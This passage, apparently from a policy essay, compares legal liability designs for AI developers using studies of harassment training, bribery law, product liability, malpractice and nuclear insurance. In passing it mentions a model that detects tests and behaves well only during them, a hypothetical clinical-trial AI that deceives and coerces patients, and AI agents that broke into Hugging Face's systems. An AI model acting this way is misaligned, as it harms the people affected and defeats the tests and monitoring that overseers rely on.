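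These findings are limited because women's share of management can change for many reasons and employers chose when to adopt a programme. Dobbin and Kalev controlled for other personnel policies and for fixed features of each workplace, but their data end in 2002 and depend on what employers remembered about earlier decades. They also measured the effects of the programmes, not of the legal defence.

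Even so, the study exposes a weakness in compliance defences. A court that gives an employer credit for having a harassment programme may reward all three kinds, although only one seems to have helped. At an AI company, the closest equivalent of manager training would be teaching the staff who watch its agents to recognise trouble and giving them the authority to stop a test. OpenAI's monitoring tool worked on 27 June, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. A court that gave credit for the tool alone would have overlooked the staff's failure to stop the evaluation, which was more important.

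Employee training may have backfired because men resented it, which a developer does not have to worry about when retraining a model. But a model can learn to detect tests and behave well only during them, in which case its test results would also mislead a court.

### Cosmetic compliance and the value of inspectors

Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) makes a broader case against compliance defences. American law reduces liability for companies with "effective" internal compliance programmes in fields from environmental protection to health care. Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they do not. She argues that this is because courts and agencies cannot tell which programmes work, so a company adopts the cheapest one a court will accept, and its liability falls even if its conduct stays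 the same.

Dobbin and Kalev's results for manager training suggest that some programmes do change conduct and are not just for show. Their other results support Krawiec's explanation, since a judge who saw only an employer's policies and attendance records could not have told helpful training from harmful training. The problem would be worse for alignment, where even specialists disagree.

Authorities can get better information by sending inspectors. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had selected at random and inspected with 409 similar ones that it could have selected but did not. All were in dangerous industries. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. The study found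 no loss of jobs or sales.

This is some of the best evidence for a safety duty that can be enforced before anyone is harmed, because the employers were selected at random rather than volunteering, which safer employers might have been more likely to do. But a factory inspector knows what an unguarded blade looks like and what to do about it. Someone inspecting an AI system could recognise poor containment almost as easily, but would find poor training harder to recognise.

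### The record of the UK Bribery Act

Britain's offence of failing to prevent bribery has been in force since July 2011. The Ministry of Justice's 2018 memorandum on the *Bribery Act 2010* recorded two prosecutions and three deferred prosecution agreements in nearly seven years. The amounts below exclude interest and prosecutors' costs.

| Company | Outcome | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bank | Agreement, 2015 | $31.2 million, including $6 million in compensation to Tanzania |
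| Sweett Group | Guilty plea, 2015 | £2.25 million |
| "XYZ Ltd", a small exporter | Agreement, 2016 | About £6.5 million |
| Rolls-Royce | Agreement, 2017 | About £497 million |
| Skansen Interiors | Conviction by a jury, 2018 | Nothing |

Skansen paid no fine because it had no assets left. After prosecutors charged it in 2014, it stopped trading and its business passed to its parent company. The judge said he would have fined it if it had been able to pay. An AI developer could similarly weaken a penalty by moving its models and staff to another company in its group, unless the law made the whole group liable.

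A low number of cases could mean that the Act deters bribery or that prosecutors rarely detect it. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2019 partly attributed the low number of prosecutions to the secrecy of bribery and the length of investigations, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. After 23 evidence sessions and 61 written submissions, the committee concluded that the Act was an example to other countries, and its chairman, Lord Saville, said that "not a single witness had any major criticisms" (UK Parliament, *Bribery Act 2010 “an exemplary piece of legislation”, say Lords Committee*, 2019). The committee's remit included whether the Act had reduced corrupt conduct (Ministry of Justice, *Government response to the House of Lords Select Committee*, 2019). But witnesses' opinions cannot establish that, and many of the people who know such a law best are lawyers and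 compliance specialists who work with it.

The government commissioned a survey of how 500 small and medium-sized companies that exported goods, or planned to, had responded to the Act. About four in ten said they had procedures to prevent bribery, which the survey defined as anything they thought helped. Half of those companies had spent £1,000 or less on them. Nearly three-quarters of the companies that had heard of the Act did not know about the official guidance. The survey did not measure whether companies paid fewer bribes.

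*Bribes and Firm Value* (Zeume, 2017) found that British companies with business in corrupt countries lost stock market value when Parliament passed the Act, and afterwards expanded less in those countries. In the simple economic model, a company with a secure defence of good care has no reason to reduce its activity. These companies may have doubted that their procedures would satisfy a court, or may have found contracts hard to win without bribes. If doubt was the reason, a similar offence for AI could lead developers to withdraw from risky uses even when their precautions were good. That would be welcome for some uses but harmful for others, such as medical advice.

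Enforcement has remained slow. The Serious Fraud Office's settlement with Ultra Electronics in May 2026 ended an eight-year investigation, according to Alston & Bird (2026), and was the office's first deferred prosecution agreement since 2021. Spotlight on Corruption's *SFO secures £15 million bribery settlement with UK defence company Ultra Electronics* (2026) describes the settlement as the office's first successful action over corporate bribery since 2022, when the mining and trading company Glencore received a £276 million penalty. The office's prosecution of London Mining collapsed in the first half of 2026, according to Law360's *The Top White-Collar Crime Cases In 2026* (2026).

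Part of the delay in the Ultra case was deliberate. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*, prosecutors withdrew from negotiations because the conditions for a meaningful agreement weren't in place, and returned only after the company had new owners and leaders. Ultra must now report on its compliance programme every year for three years. Waiting this long may suit a defence company that sells similar products for decades, but AI changes much faster. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, the year the Ultra investigation began. A penalty imposed eight years after an AI accident would concern a model nobody used any more, and perhaps safety methods everyone had abandoned.

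Clifford Chance is not surprised by the lack of publicised cases under the newer fraud offence, because large fraud investigations take years. The first year therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the offence prevents fraud.

The wider rule for attributing senior managers' crimes to their company has covered all offences since 29 June 2026, and it may make companies less willing to report themselves. Deferred prosecution agreements are available for only some economic crimes, so a company that reports a manager's misconduct may give prosecutors the evidence for a conviction it cannot negotiate its way out of. Clifford Chance expects decisions about self-reporting to become more finely balanced. A legislature that wanted AI developers to disclose incidents would need to avoid discouraging them in the same way.

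### Product liability and research

The best-known study of liability and innovation is W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). It compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using insurance data to estimate each company's expected product liability costs. Up to a moderate level, companies facing higher liability costs spent more on research in proportion to their sales. At the average level in the sample, liability was associated with 15 per cent more research spending. At very high levels, liability was associated with less innovation.

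The extra research went mainly into products rather than manufacturing processes, as one would expect if courts were penalising defective designs. This supports the claim that making companies pay for harm can lead them to look for safer designs. But a comparison between companies cannot fully separate the effect of liability from other differences between industries, and not all product research concerns safety. The study also covers American product liability as a whole, which mixes the two rules, so it is better evidence about how much companies should pay than about whether taking care should excuse them from paying.

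For AI, it is hard to predict the point at which higher liability costs would start to discourage research instead of encouraging it. Insurers could estimate liability costs for ladders and lawnmowers from years of claims, but they have few claims for AI agents, and one catastrophe could cost more than all the earlier accidents combined. A rule that encouraged developers to research ordinary failures might still drive them out of a line of work if it also exposed them to ruinous liability.

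*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) studies a case in which liability drove companies away. In the 1980s a small company named Vitek sold jaw implants that were coated with a form of Teflon and often broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw material. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent far more defending them than it had earned from the sales. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

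Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, which the lawsuits did not affect. After 1990, implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. Patents for implant materials did not fall significantly, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. In 1998 Congress protected these suppliers from most such lawsuits.

DuPont resembles the companies that supply data, cloud computing or software tools to AI developers more than it resembles a frontier developer, whose main business is the risky product itself. If victims of an insolvent developer could sue its suppliers, the suppliers might stop serving smaller laboratories, which would lose tools they need for all their work, including safety research. A developer might also do as DuPont did and stop offering its product for a use that earns it little, such as answering medical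 questions.

In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), Galasso and Luo examined research aimed directly at safety. In late 2009, American news organisations reported that hospital scanners had exposed hundreds of patients to excessive radiation. Galasso and Luo found that patents and new products that reduced radiation doses then increased relative to those in similar technologies. They attribute this mainly to buyers' greater awareness of the risk, not to a new liability rule.

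Publicity about the Hugging Face breach could have a similar effect on alignment research, whichever liability rule applies. But while hospitals could compare scanners by the dose each delivered, customers have no equivalent measure of how likely an AI agent is to break into somebody else's computer, so they cannot easily reward the developer with the safest model.

### When employers became liable without fault

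Few places have switched cleanly from negligence to strict liability, but American states came close with workplace accidents, mostly between 1911 and 1920. Until then, an injured worker had to prove that his employer had been careless, and could still lose if he or a fellow worker had been careless too. Workers' compensation laws made employers pay for injuries regardless of who was at fault, but limited the payments.

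In *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (1976), James Chelius found that death rates from machinery fell after states changed their laws. But in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987), Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose after the change.

Fishback's explanation concerns who could prevent the accidents. Miners often worked in small, separate rooms, where a foreman might visit once or twice a day, and they earned more by digging more coal. Better accident compensation may have made them more willing to take risks, while their employers found it cheaper to pay that compensation than to supervise every room. In a factory, by contrast, the employer chose the machines and could put guards on them.

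An AI developer running its own agents is more like the factory owner, since it has far more control over the agents than the victims do. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot supervise the copies other people run, so it has less control than the mine owner, who could at least send a foreman occasionally.

The historical comparison is flawed because the states' new laws both removed the need to prove fault and raised the total that many employers paid, since workers had often recovered nothing under the old system. Some of the fall in machinery deaths may therefore have come from higher payments rather than from strict liability itself. Both studies could also count deaths across many workplaces every year, whereas AI developers may go years without a major accident and then have a disastrous one.

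### Doctors and the standard of care

There is far more data on medical malpractice, but it covers a different part of the comparison. Doctors are liable only for negligence, so studies of malpractice reform mostly show what happens when a negligence rule becomes more or less costly, or when courts change what they count as reasonable care.

In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Janet Currie and W. Bentley MacLeod studied millions of American births from 1989 to 2001. Some states had limited damages for pain and suffering, which reduced what a careless doctor or his insurer might have to pay. Others had changed the rule that let a patient collect the whole award from any one defendant, which was usually the hospital because it had the most money. This change made doctors liable for more of their own mistakes.

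Complications of labour and the use of procedures such as caesarean sections rose after states limited damages, and fell after states made each defendant pay for its own share. The results suggest that doctors take more care when they bear more of the cost of their own errors. Similar reasoning would favour placing liability on the company that can prevent an AI's harmful act, rather than the one with the most money.

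*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examines American military hospitals, where service members on active duty could not sue for malpractice but family members treated there could. The hospitals spent about 5 per cent less on inpatient treatment for patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. At least some of the care that liability had encouraged was therefore wasted, as the economic model predicts when the legal standard of care is uncertain.

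The content of the standard also matters. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, studied states that switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national custom. The gap between those states' use of various treatments and the national average shrank by 30 to 50 per cent. Patients' health did not measurably change, which suggests that the standard doctors had moved toward was no better for patients than the old one.

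*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Anupam Jena, 2016) found a more encouraging result. When a change in the standard required doctors to match better practice elsewhere, the quality of treatment seemed to improve. It did not seem to get worse when the standard fell or when states limited damages. Together, the two studies support a negligence rule where courts can identify better practice, but give little reason to expect the rule to lead to the discovery of better practice. This is a serious limitation for alignment, because no state or country has a settled method for others to copy.

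Most doctors have insurance that covers nearly all of an award, and their premiums often depend more on their speciality and location than on their own record. That may explain why some studies find that doctors respond little to changes in damages. A few large AI companies would probably bear much more of a big award themselves, so they might respond more strongly, at least until the harm exceeded what they could pay.

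### Why the effect on alignment work is hard to measure

Dobbin and Kalev studied 805 employers, and Currie and MacLeod studied millions of births. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they do not publish comparable figures for their spending on alignment. The laws of 2025 and 2026 also came during a year of accidents, resignations and public alarm, any of which could have changed the companies' behaviour.

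Too few companies have revenue near the $500 million threshold in California's and New York's laws, so comparing developers just above it with those just below would tell us little. Researchers could learn more by comparing each company with itself before and after a rule changes, for example by measuring how long it takes to respond to an alert or repair a known fault. They would need records that developers now have little obligation to share.

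Counting reported incidents would be easier but could mislead for the same reason that counting harassment complaints does. A new reporting duty may increase the number of known incidents even as models become safer, and a harsh liability rule may reduce that number by making companies more secretive.

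## How could one regime combine the two?

A law can make a company pay for every harm it causes and still charge it less if it monitored its operations and reported what it found. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) recommends such a rule for companies whose employees break the law. More recent proposals for AI combine the two kinds of liability differently, by adding damages for near misses or by protecting developers that meet a standard.

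### A lower penalty for companies that monitor

In Arlen's earlier example, monitoring raised a strictly liable company's expected penalty from 2 to 3, because the authorities learned of more violations. Suppose the law keeps the fine at 100 for a company that does not monitor but cuts it to 50 for one that does. A company that monitors has a 3 per cent chance of paying (5 per cent times 60 per cent), so it expects to pay 1.5. That is 0.5 less than the 2 it would expect without monitoring, so it will spend up to 0.5 on monitoring.

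This may still be too little. If each violation causes harm of 30, monitoring reduces the expected harm from 3 to 1.5, so it is worth spending up to 1.5 on monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman would set each fine by dividing the harm by the chance of detection. The fine would then be 50 for a company that monitors (30 divided by 60 per cent) and 150 for one that does not (30 divided by 20 per cent).

| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
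|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 3 | 1.5 |
| Expected penalty if the fine is always 100 | 2 | 3 |
| Expected penalty if the fine is 100, or 50 with monitoring | 2 | 1.5 |
| Expected penalty if the fine is 150, or 50 with monitoring | 3 | 1.5 |

Under the rule in the last row, the company's expected penalty equals the harm it is likely to do. A company that monitors well still pays for each detected violation, which it would not do under a failure-to-prevent offence. The rule therefore keeps strict liability's incentives to find better training methods and to do less of a dangerous activity.

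The company could make separate payments to the victim and the state. The victim could receive 30 in every case, while the state collected a further 20 from a company that monitored and 120 from one that did not. Good monitoring would then reduce the fine without reducing the victim's compensation.

The company must also have a reason to report what it finds. Once it has discovered a violation, it pays 50 if it reports it, while if it stays silent it pays 150 only if the authorities find out anyway. It will therefore report only if the chance of being found out is above one in three. If that chance were one in ten, the penalty for an unreported violation would have to exceed 500. AI agents that act on distant computers may require penalties that large, because outsiders often cannot tell whose agents they were.

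The main drawback of this regime is that courts must judge whether the monitoring was good enough. Arlen and Kraakman think this is easier than it sounds, because a court need only find one worthwhile measure the company left out. They also consider a simpler rule, under which the fine falls automatically as the chance of detection rises. Courts would then not have to judge the monitoring, but a company that had already discovered a violation would usually still lose money by reporting it.

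They warn against making the lower fine all or nothing, because a company that expects to fail one duty may give up on the rest. Instead, they would often give separate credit for monitoring and for reporting.

Their rule needs some adjustment for AI. Employees break fewer laws when they expect the company to catch them because they could lose their jobs or savings, but an AI agent has neither. Monitoring an agent must instead reduce harm by stopping it or by showing its developer what to correct. OpenAI would owe Hugging Face compensation however well it had monitored the agent, but the size of its fine would depend largely on how its staff responded to the alert of 27 June.

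The regime is also weaker if compensation alone would bankrupt the developer, because a further penalty then adds no deterrent. For such cases, Arlen and Kraakman suggest that the government inspect monitoring programmes and penalise bad ones before any violation occurs. Illinois's annual audits could supply some of the evidence.

### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Nobody can sue after human extinction, and no company could compensate the families of a million victims. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for these risks in advance. Developers would be strictly liable for smaller harms, and would pay punitive damages when one of those harms suggested that a much larger one had been possible.

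The attack on Hugging Face is a plausible candidate. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) describes the data known to have been compromised as fairly benign but finds it easy to imagine agents reaching more sensitive targets.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Each claimant's punitive damages would be:

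S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

- S is the punitive damages that one claimant receives.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or releasing the model.
- Cₚ is the claimant's ordinary compensation, and Cₜ is the total that the developer should expect to pay all claimants.
- Eₚ measures how far preventing this kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, Eₚ is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2.
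- Eₐ is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

The developer pays for the whole catastrophic risk, and the formula divides the payment among the claimants. Claimants get more if their injuries are larger or more closely connected to that risk.

Suppose the model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, N is $1 billion. Suppose also that the developer should expect to pay $20 million in ordinary compensation, and that Eₐ is 0.5. Two patients have each suffered a $2 million injury, one because the system deceived the patient (Eₚ = 1) and the other because it misread a dosage table (Eₚ = 0.1). The deceived patient receives $200 million in punitive damages and the other patient receives $20 million.

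Weil argues that developers could not reduce their punitive damages by suppressing the small incidents and leaving the large risk alone. For example, a developer might add a filter that stops the system from deceiving trial patients without changing its tendency to deceive. If the filter halved the injuries, Cₜ would fall to $10 million, each remaining claimant's share would double, and the developer would still expect to pay $1 billion. To lower that amount, the developer would have to reduce N.

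Weil allows one exception, for a developer that eliminates the small harms completely. The exception may be wider than it looks, because it depends on how a court measures Cₜ. Weil defines Cₜ as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. Suppose each model poses a $1 billion risk, and developers suppress small harms so that only one in ten equally dangerous models causes a visible injury. If courts divide by actual harm, a developer pays $1 billion one time in ten, so it expects to pay only $100 million for a $1 billion risk. Dividing by expected harm would correct this, but the rare award would then be $10 billion, which the developer might be unable to pay.

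N is also very hard to estimate. If the model had a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, that alone would add $80 billion to N. A jury's estimate of one tiny probability could therefore outweigh everything else in the case. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil answered that juries need only be roughly right on average. This works if the developer can pay any award. But if an overestimate would bankrupt the developer, it never pays the full excess, so overestimates no longer balance underestimates.

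Weil suggests that safety researchers could help by testing which routes to catastrophe a model is capable of taking and how likely it is to take them. But a developer that ran such tests might produce evidence that supports a larger award against it. Weil would also count what the developer should have known, so it would gain less by not testing. Claimants would still need outside experts with access to the model.

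American law presents further obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The deceived patient's award would be a hundred times her compensation. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness but not the constitutional limit.

Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly if developers expect warning incidents to be rare. Compulsory insurance is partly meant for that case. A developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover a model before training or releasing it, and the required cover would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities. The insurer might be more cautious than a chief executive who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

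Weil told AXRP that policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. Punitive damages would cover risks above the insurable amount, which would rise if a company could buy $100 billion of cover. But insurers may not want the business. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to build a proper market for AI insurance. Without such a market, compulsory insurance could stop development. Weil might accept some delay, since he wants a developer that doubts its model's safety to wait for better tools.

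### Protection in exchange for disclosure

Weil wants safety regulation to leave the right to sue intact. A safe harbour limits that right by protecting a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions.

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors that its AI makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, test results and limitations, and a specification of how the model should behave. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and suitable uses. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

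These conditions concern openness rather than safety. A developer could disclose that its diagnostic tool often misses a certain tumour, leave the fault unfixed and keep its immunity. A patient could still sue a doctor who ignored the warning. But if the doctor used the tool reasonably, the patient might recover nothing.

The bill would give developers mixed incentives to investigate faults. Disclosing a fault makes it much less dangerous to the company in court, which should encourage candour. But once a company discovers a serious new fault, it has 30 days to update its documents, and it can lose its immunity if it misses that deadline and harm results. A company can avoid triggering the deadline by not looking for faults.

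The bill defines a good model card partly by comparison with those of industry peers, so the industry would largely set its own standard. The more the leading developers published, the higher that standard would be. The bill would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because no professional was using the agents to serve a client.

### California's SB 813

SB 813 began as a much broader safe harbour. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers and deployers a defence to claims for injury or property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional. The committee imagined a company that noticed serious faults in a certified self-driving system, deployed the cars anyway and killed a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could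 not have sued the company or the developer.

The private organisations would have written their own plans for certifying models, and the attorney general could not have changed those plans. The committee feared that the organisations would compete for clients by lowering their standards. It also observed that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of them.

The committee was also concerned that a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers or do more than the certificate required. The attorney general could have withdrawn an organisation's approval if its methods became obsolete, but a model certified under an outdated test would have kept its protection until someone acted.

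The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken care, which a claimant could rebut with evidence. This would have reversed the starting point of Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. A later version would have created a state commission and state safety standards. Amendments of 24 August 2026 removed both, and BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed the amendments.

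Governor Newsom signed SB 813 in September, along with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). By then the bill no longer included the safe harbour. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how to approve independent auditors, but it does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

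This deals sensibly with standards that lag behind the science. The agency must review its criteria regularly, and a claimant can argue that an audit used an old test or missed a danger researchers already knew about. But developers gain less from volunteering for an audit, since it guarantees them nothing in court and may find something a claimant could use.

The auditors' independence also depends on who pays them. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of AI processing, on credits that OpenAI paid for. SB 813 lets auditors charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. An auditor that wants repeat business may still hesitate to report unfavorable findings.

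### The nuclear precedent

The United States has combined safety duties with liability for nuclear accidents since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage private companies to build reactors. An operator needs a federal licence and must buy $500 million of insurance for each large power plant. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, although Congress must consider what to do about any remaining losses.

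After a serious accident, operators give up the defence that they were not at fault, so victims can claim without proving carelessness. The licensing rules still require operators to take care beforehand. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, far below the limit, and no American accident has needed the upper layer of cover.

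Sharing the cost of accidents among operators could work for AI. If five frontier developers backed a $15 billion fund, each could owe $3 billion for another's accident, so each would have a reason to share safety methods and object to a rival's recklessness. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. But power companies seldom compete for the same customers, whereas AI developers compete intensely and would be reluctant to let rivals inspect their models.

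The liability cap is harder to justify. Kierans and colleagues point out that it does not limit the harm itself, though they think a similar cap could persuade AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. The earlier example of a developer that might cause $200 billion of harm shows how a cap can increase risk. With $50 billion in assets and no cap, a strictly liable developer would choose the $200 million safety regime, at an expected total cost of $250 million. With a $16 billion cap, it would choose the $50 million regime, at an expected total cost of $130 million. The risk of disaster would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, adding $800 million to the expected harm.

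A licence can make up for this by requiring the better regime. Nuclear regulators can do this because they have decades of experience with reactors that stay in one place. Regulators have no approved design for alignment to check a model against, so an AI licence would work better for containment, monitoring and security against theft than for alignment. Kierans and colleagues note that a nuclear operator remains liable for what third parties do if its security was inadequate. The same rule would be easy to apply to stolen models.

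### The designs compared

| Design | Payment to victims | Reward for new safety methods | Willingness to investigate | If harm exceeds the developer's assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arlen and Kraakman's mixed regime | Full, if the discount applies only to the fine | Strong, since every detected harm costs money | Strong, if silence costs more than reporting | Weak without inspections beforehand |
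| Weil's proposal | Full, plus punitive damages | Strong, including for methods that reduce catastrophic risk | Mixed, since tests may increase the award | Useful if warning incidents occur and insurance is available |
| RISE Act | Nothing from the developer for covered errors | Weak | Mixed; protects disclosed faults but sets a deadline after discovery | No help |
| SB 813 as introduced | Usually nothing if the model was certified | Only for methods that certification required | Weak after certification | Helps only if certification was demanding |
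| SB 813 as signed | As under existing law | Little change | Slightly stronger, if courts value audits | Little change |
| Price-Anderson model | Without proof of fault, up to the cap | Weak for harm above the cap | Depends on the regulator | Shared fund pays up to the cap; licensing must prevent the rest |

Some of these parts conflict. Weil's punitive damages would charge a developer for harm it could never pay for in full, while a liability cap would excuse it from paying for that same harm. A legislature that adopted both would have to exempt punitive damages from the cap.

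Other parts fit together well. A legislature could use SB 813's audits to decide which developers qualify for Arlen and Kraakman's lower fine, while leaving compensation unchanged. If the auditors' standard fell behind the science, some developers would get the lower fine without deserving it. But the people their systems injured would still receive full compensation, and the developers would still save money by preventing further injuries.
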